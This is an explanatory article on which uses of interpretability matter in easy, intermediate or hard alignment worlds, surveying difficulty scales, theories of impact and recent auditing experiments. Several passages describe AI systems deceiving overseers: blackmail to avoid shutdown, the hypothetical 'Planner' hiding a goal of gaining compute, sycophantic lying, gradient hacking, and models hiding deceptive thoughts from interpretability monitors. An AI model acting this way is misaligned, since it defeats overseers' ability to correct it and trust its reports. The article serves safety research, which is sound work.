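# Which uses of interpretability matter if AI alignment is easy, moderately hard or very hard

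## What are easy, intermediate and hard alignment worlds?

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that their developers and users intend. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model, rather than of its outputs. Many researchers expect interpretability to help with alignment, but how much it helps depends on how hard alignment turns out to be. If ordinary training already produces trustworthy systems, interpretability is a convenience. It matters far more if a system can learn to behave well when someone is checking but not otherwise. If no alignment method will be ready in time, interpretability might be most useful for convincing governments and companies of that. Researchers call these possibilities "worlds". Any one of them may already be true, but nobody knows which.

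### Why nobody knows how hard alignment is

Developers create a modern AI model by training a neural network, a large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights, rather than by programming its behaviour line by line. Training tunes the weights first so that the network predicts human text, then so that it gives answers that people or other AI models rate highly. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) notes that in almost all cases developers do not understand the resulting mechanisms.

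Ratings work as long as the rater can tell good work from bad. Anthropic's strategy statement, *Core views on AI safety* (2023), illustrates this limit with chess, where a novice can hardly spot a grandmaster's bad moves. People who rate a system more competent than themselves are in the novice's position, and they may not notice if the system's goals conflict with theirs.

Most of the evidence so far comes from models whose work people could still check, and it is fairly encouraging. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, reported that successive Claude models improved a good deal during 2025 on his team's best measure, automated auditing. In these audits, one AI model sets up a scenario and tries to provoke the model under test into misbehaving, and another grades the result. "Agentic misalignment", such as blackmailing people to avoid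 a shutdown, fell to almost nothing after some simple additions to the training data. But Leike described this as alignment "on easy mode", because researchers could still read and understand what the models produced.

His colleague Evan Hubinger had made a similar point two months earlier, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He thought current models were pretty well aligned and that the failures seen so far were the easy kind, since the misbehaving models wrote out their bad reasoning in plain words. He worried most about training on long real-world tasks, such as running a business for profit, because they reward a system for gathering resources and influence. Developers had done little of that training when he wrote.

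Other researchers reach very different conclusions from much the same evidence. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work, and that David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British research agency, cut his estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%. In contrast, *The Problem* (2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says its research scientists expect an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI this decade. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Hubinger put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%. These people disagree more about how far the behaviour of today's models will carry over to systems that nobody can check than about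 how today's models behave.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

In March 2023 Anthropic divided the range from "very easy" to "impossible" into three scenarios and said what it would do in each.

In the optimistic scenario, safety failures in advanced AI carry very little risk of catastrophe because existing techniques are largely enough. Anthropic named two such techniques. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. In Constitutional AI, an AI model supplies much of that feedback by following a list of written principles. The remaining dangers are misuse, mass automation and shifts of power between countries. Anthropic expected its alignment work to matter less in this scenario. That work would speed up useful applications and reduce everyday harms, and the company might turn towards advising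 policymakers.

In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is possible or even plausible, but a large enough scientific and engineering effort prevents it. Anthropic's task would be to identify the risks and to find and spread safe ways of training powerful systems. In "medium-easy" cases within this scenario, researchers could make good progress by refining methods like Constitutional AI. In "medium-hard" cases, Anthropic wrote, "succeeding at mechanistic interpretability seems like our best bet". Mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse engineer a network into algorithms people can follow. Anthropic hoped this would allow something like a code review, in which auditors read through a model and either find the unsafe parts or give strong guarantees that there are none, but it called the project "a big, risky bet".

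In the pessimistic scenario, people cannot control a system broadly smarter than they are or give it values, so nobody should build one. Anthropic's role would be to collect evidence that safety techniques fail and to warn others. For a "near-pessimistic" variant, Anthropic suggested halting AI progress while researchers work on safety. A pessimistic world may look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist.

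In the same document, Anthropic divides safety research into two kinds. "Alignment capabilities" research develops new methods for training models to be helpful and honest. "Alignment science", which includes mechanistic interpretability, tests whether those methods worked. Anthropic says that if alignment is tractable, the training methods may be its most valuable research. The harder alignment is, the more everyone depends on alignment science to find flaws in those methods. If alignment is nearly impossible, researchers would need alignment science to make the case for stopping.

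### Olah's scale

In mid-2023 Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, posted a chart that marked five levels of difficulty along the same range. Aligning very capable AI might be trivial, as hard as building a steam engine, as hard as the Apollo moon programme, as hard as settling P versus NP, or impossible. P versus NP is a computer science question, then open for half a century, about whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. Olah drew curves for different camps, each showing how much probability the camp gives to each level of difficulty.

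The chart was informal, and its landmarks differ in more than the amount of work they took. *How hard a problem is alignment?* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that work in person-years. The estimates are rough and come largely from AI models that its author asked to research them. Making steam engines safe took about 15,000 to 30,000 person-years over two centuries, and rocketry up to and including Apollo took about 3.5 million. P versus NP had taken only 3,000 to 6,000, but it sits beyond Apollo on the chart because more money and people would not obviously solve it, while a new idea might. The right-hand side of the scale therefore measures how far alignment depends on a conceptual breakthrough. The post estimates that alignment research has taken 3,600 to 27,000 person-years so far and is 10 to 20% done, which makes alignment harder than steam-engine safety and probably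 easier than Apollo.

Hubinger uses the chart too. He wrote that if developers only have to train away bad behaviour that they can easily detect, the world is in the trivial or steam-engine range, and he expects success. He thinks Apollo-level difficulty is still very possible and is somewhat sceptical of P versus NP. A later reply, *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, objects to his confidence about the easy end and predicts failure even there unless governments and developers take the risk of extinction more seriously. In an easy world the technique exists, but someone still has to use it. The history of steam engines supports the objection, since they were useful for a long time while their boilers kept exploding.

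### Martin's ten levels

Landmarks like these indicate how much work alignment needs but not what kind. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (Martin, 2023) divides Olah's line into levels, each defined by the technique that would be sufficient to align "transformative" AI, meaning systems powerful enough to change the world's overall situation. Each technique builds on those at the levels below it.

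| Level | What is enough to align transformative AI | World |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary training, provided nobody sets reckless goals | Easy |
| 2 | Careful use of human feedback | Easy |
| 3 | Human feedback plus feedback from AI models (Constitutional AI) | Easy |
| 4 | Scalable oversight: AI help that lets people judge work beyond their own ability | Intermediate |
| 5 | Scalable oversight, with AI models also doing research to improve it | Intermediate |
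| 6 | Oversight that uses advanced interpretability | Intermediate |
| 7 | Experiments on dangerous systems that people can still contain | Intermediate |
| 8 | A theory, in advance, of how models generalise | Hard |
| 9 | A new kind of AI in place of deep learning | Hard |
| 10 | Nothing | Hard |

Two assumptions divide the ladder. The first, which applies above level 3, is that a system that understands its own situation and earns perfect ratings from people has probably learned to produce what the raters want to see instead of pursuing the goal they had in mind. The second, which applies above level 7, is that a system's abilities will at some point grow so suddenly that earlier alignment methods stop working and nobody can experiment on it safely. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares calls this a "sharp left turn".

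Interpretability becomes necessary at level 6. A follow-up post, *How difficult is AI Alignment?* (2024), uses two invented AI systems to show why it isn't necessary sooner. Helper, an assistant, wants high ratings now. When asked whether an economic policy will raise the budget deficit, a question no human expert can answer, it gives the false answer that its overseer would like to hear. Helper belongs at level 4 or 5 because it is dishonest as soon as it thinks it will escape immediate penalty, so better oversight can set up such situations and catch it. Planner, a factory scheduler, has a long-term goal of acquiring computing power. It would not tell Helper's lie, because the lie would come out eventually. It writes excellent schedules, passes up small gains and quietly studies the factory's network until it is certain of success. This is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well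 because it expects tests or training, while holding other goals. No behavioural test is guaranteed to expose Planner, so the overseers need evidence from inside the model. At level 6, that evidence is good enough for them to detect and penalise internal processes that go along with deception, such as a suspicious amount of computation on a simple question.

At level 7 this stops working, because the system changes its internal processes so that interpretability tools do not detect them. It may also resist training, which researchers call gradient hacking. The follow-up post imagines a chess program with a hidden goal of keeping pawns on the board. Whenever training starts to teach it to sacrifice pawns, it makes a few blunders elsewhere, and training corrects those instead. Level 7 is not counted among the hard worlds because people can still contain such a system. They can provoke its bad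 behaviour in the laboratory, leave that behaviour in place and use interpretability and oversight tools to learn where it comes from. Interpretability can no longer certify that a model is safe at this level, but these experiments may suggest methods that later make models safer.

In the comments under Martin's post, the alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed a different ranking, which could affect how uses of interpretability are sorted by level. He argued that human feedback directly rewards deceiving the human, as when a robot hand learned to look as if it were grasping a ball, so he would trust plain prompting in worlds too hard for RLHF. He also ranked experiments with dangerous systems much lower, at fourth-easiest, because he thought nobody would need oversight tools if a sandbox test really showed how a system would behave. Martin replied that level 7 means studying systems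 already known to misbehave, in the hope of finding general rules, rather than testing a system and then releasing it.

Joseph Bloom, who works on interpretability, doubted the whole approach. He wrote that a scale that describes reality by which solutions would work rests on conjecture about systems nobody has observed, and that doctors would learn little from ranking diseases by how hard they guess each one is to cure. Martin largely agreed. He had written for people in governance and strategy who need to orient themselves, and he compared the scale to a poster in a military triage tent.

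Martin placed interpretability at level 6 because he judged that oversight with interpretability can do more than oversight without it, though he allowed that interpretability might turn out easier to achieve than scalable oversight. The ladder is therefore not evidence that interpretability matters most in the upper intermediate worlds, because it assumes this. Only experiments can show whether interpretability tools catch what behavioural tests miss.

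### Where the lines fall

The easy worlds are levels 1 to 3, the intermediate worlds levels 4 to 7 and the hard worlds levels 8 to 10. The 2024 follow-up post divides the levels the same way. Martin's original table marked easy cases green and intermediate cases orange or red, and used black for cases where alignment is probably impossible in practice. Level 8 counts as hard here because, although a good enough theory would still succeed, it would have to be right before anyone could safely test it.

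The levels match Anthropic's scenarios fairly well. RLHF and Constitutional AI, the two techniques that define its optimistic case, are levels 2 and 3. Level 10 is its pessimistic case in the strict sense, and levels 8 and 9 are closer to the "near-pessimistic" variant, in which alignment may be solvable, but not soon.

The difficulty level can change as models improve. Martin guessed in 2023 that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, needed techniques between levels 2 and 3, and that its successor might need level 5. On this view, developers' techniques have to keep up with what the newest model requires. According to the follow-up post, that requirement depends on how developers build the system, how difficult its tasks are, and how rich the feedback must be before it does them as intended. If the necessary feedback grows slowly as the tasks get harder, the world is easy. If it grows fast, a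 company can align one model with ordinary methods and then fail with the next, despite using the same methods and seeing the same good test results. A model's good behavior in 2026 is therefore weaker evidence about how hard its successors will be to align than about the model itself.

### The basic tools of interpretability

Interpretability starts from activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of a language model computes for every word or piece of a word and passes to the next layer. They encode the information the model has computed so far. For example, the activations at the word "bank" differ between a sentence about rivers and one about loans.

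Sharkey and colleagues describe two ways to make sense of such numbers. A researcher can pick a human concept and look for the part of the network that matches it, or take the network apart, guess what each part does and test the guess.

The standard tool for the concept-led approach is the probe, a small classifier that detects one property from activations. To build one, a researcher runs the model on a few hundred statements labelled true or false, records the activations, and fits a set of weights *w* and a constant *b* so that *w · a + b* is positive when the activation *a* comes from a true statement. Such a probe might flag a new answer that the model itself represents as false. Probes are fast and take little compute, but they find correlations, so a probe can detect a property that the model never uses.

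Taking the network apart is harder. Researchers found that a single neuron, the obvious part to study, often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to get around this problem. It is a second, smaller network that rewrites each activation as a sum of many possible "features", *a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …*, where each *d* is a fixed direction and each *f* is how strongly that feature is present. Training penalises both errors in the sum and active features, so that only a few features are active at once. One feature might respond to passages about suspension bridges and little else. People, or other AI models, label a feature by looking at the texts that make it active, but the label is a guess that has to be tested separately.

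Probes and SAEs read a model's activations, while a steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to or subtracts from them as the model runs. For example, a researcher can subtract the average activation on gloomy texts from the average on cheerful ones. Adding the difference to the activations at every step should make the model's replies cheerful. Because steering changes the activations, it can help show that a direction causes a behaviour rather than merely accompanying it.

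A circuit is a group of components that together carry out a recognisable piece of computation. The textbook example is a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. The network used a Fourier transform, in effect turning numbers into angles and combining rotations, instead of adding and carrying as people would. Researchers understood this only in retrospect.

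### Black-box and white-box methods

All of these are white-box methods, meaning they use a model's weights, activations or gradients (which show how to adjust each weight during training). A black-box method uses only the model's inputs and outputs. The outputs include the reasoning many models write down before they answer, since that is also text the model produced. Anyone with an account can run black-box tests. White-box work requires access to the weights, so in practice only the company that trained the model and researchers it lets in can do it, unless the weights are public.

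In Leike's account of Claude, black-box and white-box methods work together. The weakness of automated auditing, a black-box method, is that a model may recognise the test and behave better because of it. His team used white-box methods to estimate how much this evaluation awareness mattered. For Opus 4.5, they also found and removed a training dataset that caused much of it, and the resulting model was both less aware of tests and less misaligned. Leike's best guess was that test awareness had some effect on the scores, but a minor one compared with the real improvement.

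Much of the case for interpretability depends on whether white-box methods keep that role as models grow more capable. Hubinger argues that checking behaviour must get harder with scale, because a more capable model can act aligned more convincingly. He sees no equally basic reason why checking a model's thinking should get harder, since being better at acting does not clearly make a model better at not thinking about the act. He is right at level 6, but at level 7 models learn to hide their thinking too.

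## How is interpretability supposed to make AI safer?

Interpretability makes AI safer only if someone acts on what they learn about a model, perhaps by repairing the training process, holding back a release or persuading a regulator. AI safety researchers call a proposed route from research to lower risk a "theory of impact".

### Nanda's longlist

In 2022 Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher then at Anthropic, listed 19 arguments he had heard for how interpretability could make AI safer. He wrote the list, *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*, in one to three hours and warned that its entries overlap. He later thought some were much more important than others, but he still preferred having many in mind to relying on a single fragile chain of reasoning.

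Without the overlaps, the list has seven routes. The table adds an eighth, editing a model's goals, from *Impact stories for model internals* (2023), a similar list written for a workshop of AI researchers. The last column gives ranks from a small discussion group that Nanda ran, with 1 the best.

| Route | What people would do | Entries on Nanda's list, with rank |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging training | Trace a visible fault to its cause, so that alignment research goes faster | Force-multiplier for alignment research (1) |
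| Auditing for hidden goals | Check a model that looks fine before releasing it | Auditing for deception (2), auditing a finished model (3) |
| Aiding oversight | Give whoever judges a model's work evidence of how the model produced it | Informed oversight (5), better human feedback (8), AI models that interpret other models (9), eliciting latent knowledge (10) |
| Shaping training | Use the tools while the model is still learning, to steer it away from bad goals | Intervening on training (6), tools in the loss function (13) |
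| Editing goals | Change a goal directly in the model's internals | None |
| Supporting safety claims | Show regulators and the public evidence that a system is safe | Norms for release (12), regulation (18) |
| Scientific understanding | Learn how models work and change with scale, so as to predict later ones | Predicting future systems (7), forecasting sudden jumps (11), better understanding across the field (14) |
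| Evidence for coordination | Give developers and governments grounds to slow down or to trust each other | Evidence about threats (4), awareness of how little anyone understands (16), cooperation between developers (19) |

Two of Nanda's entries fit none of these. One is only the question of whether understanding a black box could ever fail to help (15). The other is "microscope AI" (17), in which people train a system on a hard task, study how it does the task and then do it themselves, so nobody has to deploy the system.

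Debugging starts from a known fault, while auditing checks whether anything is wrong with a model that seems to work. Only an audit could expose Planner, the factory scheduler with a hidden goal, because it shows no fault for a debugger to explain. Nanda thought that auditing for deception requires much less than a full audit, since researchers might manage it by looking at random pieces of the model. He therefore saw it as the approach to use if interpretability turns out harder than he hoped.

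Oversight is harder to separate from shaping training. "Eliciting latent knowledge" means extracting information that a model has learned but that developers cannot train it to report, for example because no human can check the answer. An overseer with that information can judge the model's work better. But if the overseer's judgements are then used in training, the interpretability tool also shapes the model indirectly. Putting a tool in the loss function, the score that training is designed to lower, shapes the model directly.

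Editing a model's goals would bypass the training signal. Developers can change a model's behaviour by prompting it or training it further, but *Impact stories for model internals* suggests that changing its internals might work better when they have neither suitable data nor a suitable prompt.

### What the discussion group thought

The group favoured the force-multiplier argument most. If researchers can see why a model gives misaligned answers, they learn more from each experiment, and all kinds of alignment work speed up. The group ranked the routes that depend on institutions lowest, with regulation second to last and cooperation between developers last. Evidence about threats came fourth, although it also works largely by changing what people do. Nanda pointed out that if alignment is really hard, examples of models that seem aligned but are deceptive would make a slowdown easier to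 arrange.

These were quick scores out of ten, and Nanda asked readers not to take them seriously. Opinions still differed a year later, when three people who gave feedback on *Impact stories for model internals* before the workshop each named a different favourite: scientific understanding, model editing and auditing.

Auditing a finished model was the most controversial of the highly rated routes. Nanda was much keener on it than on using interpretability tools in training, while others in the group held the reverse view. He reasoned that a model gets no feedback on how its thoughts look to these tools, so a deceptive model might hide its deception in its outputs but not in its internals. He compared this to aliens reading his mind, since he would not know how to think deceptive thoughts that their tools would miss. Training against a tool gives the model that feedback, and he expected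 the resulting pressure to make the tool stop working.

The other side thought hiding might be fairly easy. A model could think deceptively on rare occasions, store conclusions that lead to bad actions, and later act on them without any deceptive thoughts for the tool to find. They also argued that a model can only become a sophisticated deceiver by first being an unsophisticated one. If a tool in the training loop catches unsophisticated deceivers, training may never produce one that could fool it. The tool would not have to be impossible to fool, as long as honesty is easier for the model to learn than fooling the tool.

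The main question is whether training a model against an interpretability tool removes deception before it teaches the model to hide it. Developers could avoid this question by checking a model partway through training without using the result to train it. They could then abandon a bad run before spending much money on it and try a different method. But if they choose among enough runs this way, they are still selecting for models that pass the check.

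### What Google DeepMind kept and dropped

By December 2025 Nanda was leading the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which published a shorter list with four headings.

"Science of misalignment" covers explaining bad behaviour after the fact. Suppose a model puts a security hole into the code that monitors AI systems. Its developers need to know whether it was scheming or confused, because only scheming would justify raising the alarm. This use of interpretability combines debugging with gathering evidence for coordination.

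Interpretability can also help other kinds of safety research. For instance, researchers can use a steering vector to make a model less aware that it is being tested, so that they learn more from the test. They can also compare a model's internals before and after safety training to see what the training changed.

The team also wanted to prevent models that may be misaligned from taking seriously harmful actions. Probes can monitor such a model with little extra compute because they reuse computation the model has already done. But the team thought interpretability had only a limited advantage here, because most of the work of containing an untrusted model does not involve its internals.

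The last heading covers using a model's internals to influence its training. The team warned that getting better training data is an extremely strong alternative to using interpretability for this purpose.

The most important omission is proof that a model is aligned. In 2022 Nanda described an audit in which developers would deploy a system only if they were confident it was safe. His team later chose routes that don't require such confidence, because it judged interpretability good at finding unexpected facts about a model but weak at giving a complete or precise account of it. The team preferred gathering evidence about one suspicious act to ruling out every possible problem with a model. It conceded that this is an easier problem, and that it leaves open what to do with a model that seems aligned but could be deceiving its developers. That is Planner's case, where interpretability is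 necessary according to Martin's ladder.

None of the four headings covers regulation, industry norms or microscope AI either. In a companion post, *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, the team explained that it had given up on complete reverse engineering as its goal. It now picked problems where it could measure progress and where its skills gave it an advantage over other safety researchers. It still argued that even people who expect alignment to fail and want AI progress to pause need rigorous evidence if others are to react properly to a warning sign.

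Audits are still part of the field's plans. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability for safety, groups the uses into shaping a model during training, auditing it during evaluation and monitoring it while it runs. For audits, it prioritises recall, the share of real problems that auditors catch. It also warns that people may believe a model is safe because they have analysed some of its circuits, even though dangerous behaviour comes from parts nobody has explored.

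### Sorting the routes by world

Nanda's group ranked the routes without first settling how hard alignment is. To sort them by world, it helps to multiply three numbers:

*value = chance the tool works × leftover risk × removable share*

The leftover risk is the chance of catastrophe that remains after developers have used every other method. The removable share is the fraction of that risk that people can remove once they have the tool's finding. The result is how much the tool lowers the chance of catastrophe, in percentage points.

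What an interpretability tool has to do depends on how it is meant to make AI safer. A debugging tool works if it finds the cause of a known fault, but a tool that supports a safety claim has to rule out faults that nobody has seen. *Impact stories for model internals* suggests asking how much human understanding each use needs, how rigorous or complete that understanding must be, and whether looking inside the model is essential. The first two requirements affect the chance that the tool works. If looking inside is not essential, black-box methods may already have removed most of the risk.

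The numbers below are invented, and serve only to show how the arithmetic behaves for a tool that reveals hidden goals.

| World | Chance the tool works | Leftover risk | Removable share | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.9 | 1% | 0.5 | 0.45 points |
| Intermediate | 0.4 | 20% | 0.5 | 4 points |
| Hard | 0.05 | 80% | 0.2 | 0.8 points |

In the easy world, only one point of risk is left, so even a perfect tool whose findings people always acted on perfectly could remove no more than that. In the intermediate world, the tool works less than half as often, but there is 20 times as much risk to reduce, so it removes almost nine times as much risk.

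The tool has a low value in the hard world, even though the risk is highest there, mainly because it almost never works. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* describes a hypothetical company, AGI Corp, whose methods prevent deception in every system up to human-level intelligence but fail on a more advanced one. An interpretability tool could fail in the same way after passing every test on weaker models.

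The share of risk that can be removed is also lower in the hard world, because auditors may find problems that developers can't fix. If auditors discover a hidden goal in a model, the developer can refuse to release it. But most of the risk remains if nobody knows how to train a better model and competitors carry on.

Different numbers can easily reverse the order. If the leftover risk in the easy world were 10% instead of 1%, the tool would be worth 4.5 points there, more than in the intermediate world. If better black-box tests cut the intermediate world's leftover risk to 2%, the tool's value there would fall to 0.4 points, slightly less than in the easy world. The hard world could also come first, because a researcher who wants to persuade governments to stop may need only one convincing example of deception, which is much easier than reliably catching every deceptive model. If this easier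 task raised the chance of success from 0.05 to 0.3, the tool would be worth 4.8 points.

Part of the original order follows from how people define the worlds. By definition, little risk is left in an easy world, and any tool meant to align the model scores badly in a hard one. Evidence for coordination is an exception because it can lower the risk without aligning the model.

The formula also leaves out the harm a tool can do when it fails. If people trust the failed tool, they may release a model they would otherwise have held back. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns about this false confidence. In the hard world, where the tool fails 95% of the time, its 0.8 points of benefit disappear if each failure adds about 0.84 points of risk on average. In the intermediate world, each failure would have to add about 6.7 points to cancel the benefit. An unreliable audit is therefore most likely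 to do net harm in the hard world, even though people there have the most reason to want an audit.

The values also need to be weighted by how likely each world is. *Saturating the Difficulty Levels of Alignment* suggests dividing alignment research in proportion to those probabilities, adjusted for the time left and each researcher's strengths. Its example gives a 75% chance that alignment is hard, a 20% chance that it is easy and a 5% chance that it is solved by default. The post's "easy" case still requires some work, so it is closer to the intermediate world, and its "solved by default" case is closer to the easy one.

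With those weights, the intermediate world contributes 0.8 points to the tool's expected value, the hard world 0.6 and the easy world about 0.02. So even someone who thinks alignment is probably very hard could expect this tool to do most of its good in the intermediate world. It could still make sense to spend most alignment effort on hard worlds, since other kinds of research may do better there. The calculation also doesn't show how much one more interpretability researcher would add, which depends on how many are already working on the same tool.

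## What does interpretability add when ordinary training works?

If alignment is easy, the risk of catastrophe is already low, so interpretability can do little to reduce it. But models would still make odd mistakes, pick up strange habits and learn from bad data, and developers would want to know why. Interpretability is worth using in this case only if it finds the causes faster or with less effort than asking the model, changing its prompts or searching its training data.

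### The argument for doing without it

In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie went through Nanda's longlist and rejected most of it. His broadest objection was that whatever people want to do with interpretability, "it is probably better to do it without it".

Nanda had cited induction heads, circuits that let a model continue a pattern it has seen earlier in a text, as a sign that interpretability might help predict sudden jumps in ability. Segerie replied that researchers can detect the jump that accompanies induction heads without looking inside the model, by testing during training whether it can copy random strings, and that interpretability only showed which circuits appeared at the same time. He also guessed that if Google DeepMind ever announced it had found deception in a model, it would probably have found it by ordinary prompting.

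He preferred preventing problems to inspecting AI systems for them. If developers keep the systems reasoning in plain English, people can monitor that reasoning and have less need to examine the systems' internals. He also worried that interpretability was drawing researchers away from other work. At one AI safety training programme in June 2023, 14 of the 16 final projects were on interpretability.

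A reply, *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, points out that such a critique has to show that interpretability brings no noticeable gain in safety in the vast majority of worlds. This should be easiest to defend for worlds where alignment is easy.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team regards "just get better data" as a very strong alternative to using a model's internals in training. Using internals would also require companies to change their standard training systems considerably, so the gain would have to be large. The team sees more promise in problems that better data would do little to fix, such as a model that behaves well in training but not in real use. These problems mostly arise if alignment is harder.

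### A fair contest between asking and looking

Researchers often demonstrate interpretability tools without checking whether simpler methods would have worked. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this the "elicitation confounder" in *Pando*. If an auditor could have learned how a model behaves just by asking it, success with a white-box tool may come from good questioning rather than from information inside the model.

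To separate the two, they trained 720 copies of a small language model to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. Each case had ten fields. In one scenario, the model decided whether to buy a car based on fields such as its price, condition and colour. Each rule used one to four fields. For instance, a model might buy a new car if it costs under $60,000 but a used one only if it costs under $20,000. A third of the models learned to give the true reason for each decision, a third to give no reason, and a third to give a confident false reason based on fields their rule ignored.

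An AI auditor then saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict 90 more. Some auditors saw only those ten decisions. Others also saw how the model continued after the words "yes, because" or "no, because", and others saw the output of one white-box tool.

The paper also proves a limit on how much such a tool can add. Let *D* be the ten decisions, *V* the model's explanation, *W* the tool's output, *X* a new case and *Y* the model's decision on it. If *A* is the best accuracy that anyone could reach with the information in brackets, then

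*0 ≤ A(D, V, W) − A(D, V) ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))*

Here *I* is the information the tool gives about the decision beyond what the auditor already has. The gain cannot be negative, because an ideal auditor can ignore the tool. It also cannot exceed the average amount by which the tool's output changes the auditor's estimate of the chance of a "yes", and Pinsker's inequality limits that change in terms of *I*. If the explanation gives the complete rule, the auditor can work out every decision from it, so *I* is zero and no tool can help. Otherwise the limit is loose, and a tool that supplies only 0.005 units of information could in principle add 5 percentage points. A fair coin flip carries about 0.69 of the same units.

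The auditors' accuracy on the new cases, in per cent, was as follows.

| What the auditor saw besides ten decisions | Models giving true reasons | Models giving no reasons | Models giving false reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's explanation | 81.8 | 76.4 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching (gradient-based) | 79.4 | 79.7 | 78.7 |
| Plain gradients | 75.8 | 77.9 | 77.6 |
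| SAE features | 72.0 | 74.9 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7 | 73.3 | 75.5 |

When models explained their decisions truthfully, asking them matched or beat every white-box tool. When they gave no reasons or false ones, gradient methods, which estimate how strongly each part of the input affects the decision, added roughly 3 to 5 points. SAEs and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit in any of these cases. Zhong and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that gradient scores depended heavily on whether a field was part of the rule, while the other tools' scores hardly did. For example, an SAE could show that a model was processing price without showing whether price affected the decision.

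A simple program was competitive even with the gradient methods. It used only the ten decisions and assumed that the rule was a decision tree, and it scored 77.1% on the models without reasons and 78.5% on those with false reasons. Real auditors rarely know what form a model's rule takes, so they could not rely on such an assumption.

The experiment supports Segerie less than the first column suggests. Auditors with a white-box tool did not also see the model's explanation, so the result shows that a truthful explanation helps more than gradients do, but not whether gradients would add anything to it. Each model had only 2 billion parameters, the rules were artificial, and auditors could not choose which cases to test. Zhong and colleagues argue that tools that fail in such a simple setting are unlikely to succeed in a real audit. That may be too harsh on SAEs. The experiment used ready-made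 SAEs trained before the models learned their rules, so they may have had no features for those rules.

### Does a well-behaved model know why it acts?

The truthful models in Pando had learned to state their rules. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this ability, even when alignment is easy, since a model can be honest and still be unable to explain why it made a mistake.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied mistakes and oddities that nobody had planted. In one case, Google's Gemma model said that a short function for generating random numbers would give results from 2 to 9 for the inputs 10 and 2, when the code gives 2 to 11. The function's parameters had the misleading names "max" and "min". Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 answers, but in only one of 30 after an AI investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b". The investigator explained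 thousands of behaviours this way, by editing prompts and counting what changed, for one or two dollars each.

The researchers then asked whether tools that read activations would help another AI model predict which edits would change a behaviour. They tried three tools, including SAEs, on two target models, and none helped the model predict better than it did from the conversation alone. The tools' output usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour but hardly ever connected them. One tool, which describes activations in words, explicitly connected them for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

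The models also showed no sign of special knowledge of themselves. Training a model to predict its own behaviour worked, but a different model trained on the same examples predicted the first model's behaviour equally well.

This is stronger evidence for Segerie's view than Pando is, because the behaviours were real and the models larger. *AuditBench* (2026), which tests auditing tools on models with planted hidden behaviours, also supports that view, since the best black-box tools beat the white-box ones even on the models where white-box tools did best. But Karvonen and colleagues chose behaviours that a change to the prompt could explain, and they did not let the tools alter activations, because doing so would come close to running the experiment itself. Editing prompts can show what triggers a behaviour, but not which training examples taught it.

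### The model that answered in Russian

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 had a fault of this second kind. They sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one example from Anthropic's February 2026 report on the model, it replied in Russian to a distressed message, written entirely in English, from someone drinking vodka at 3 a.m. while their mother slept in the next room.

The activations showed signs of Russian at the word "next", before the message reached "vodka", the most obvious trigger for the Russian reply. An SAE feature for Russia became active at "next", and a second model, trained to put activations into words, described the text as Russian. A few words later it described the message as broken English, probably translated from Russian. Anthropic examined five such conversations, with replies in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each, the model represented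 the language of its reply long before it began writing.

In May, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reported the rest of this case. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" still produced a Russian reply. The model seemed fixated on the user's "real" native language, and the researchers asked what training could have caused this. They suspected that someone had translated foreign-language prompts into English but left the matching replies in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to look for faint traces of the original language in an English prompt and reply in that language. The researchers later found training data that matched this description.

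In this case interpretability complemented better data, because the developers learned from the activations which data to look for. Training data attribution finds relevant data more directly, by estimating how much each training example contributed to a behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* does not generally count attribution as mechanistic interpretability, because the method looks for influential examples instead of internal mechanisms. The gradient-based versions are still white-box methods, and developers can use the results to filter the next model's data.

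### Would searching the data have been enough?

A routine check could probably have found the faulty examples, because software can easily flag an English prompt paired with a Russian reply. It would also flag legitimate pairs, such as translation requests, so someone would have had to sort through the results.

The explanation was not hard to guess either. Karvonen and colleagues told two older Claude models about the language switching, but not its cause, and asked each model ten times for its five best guesses. Opus 4.1 ranked the faulty data first in nine of the ten attempts. Opus 4.5 did worse, ranking it in the top three in six of ten. The researchers knew the cause when they wrote the description, which may have made the task easier. Even so, a developer who had asked a model for ideas and checked the first few would have had a good chance of finding the problem.

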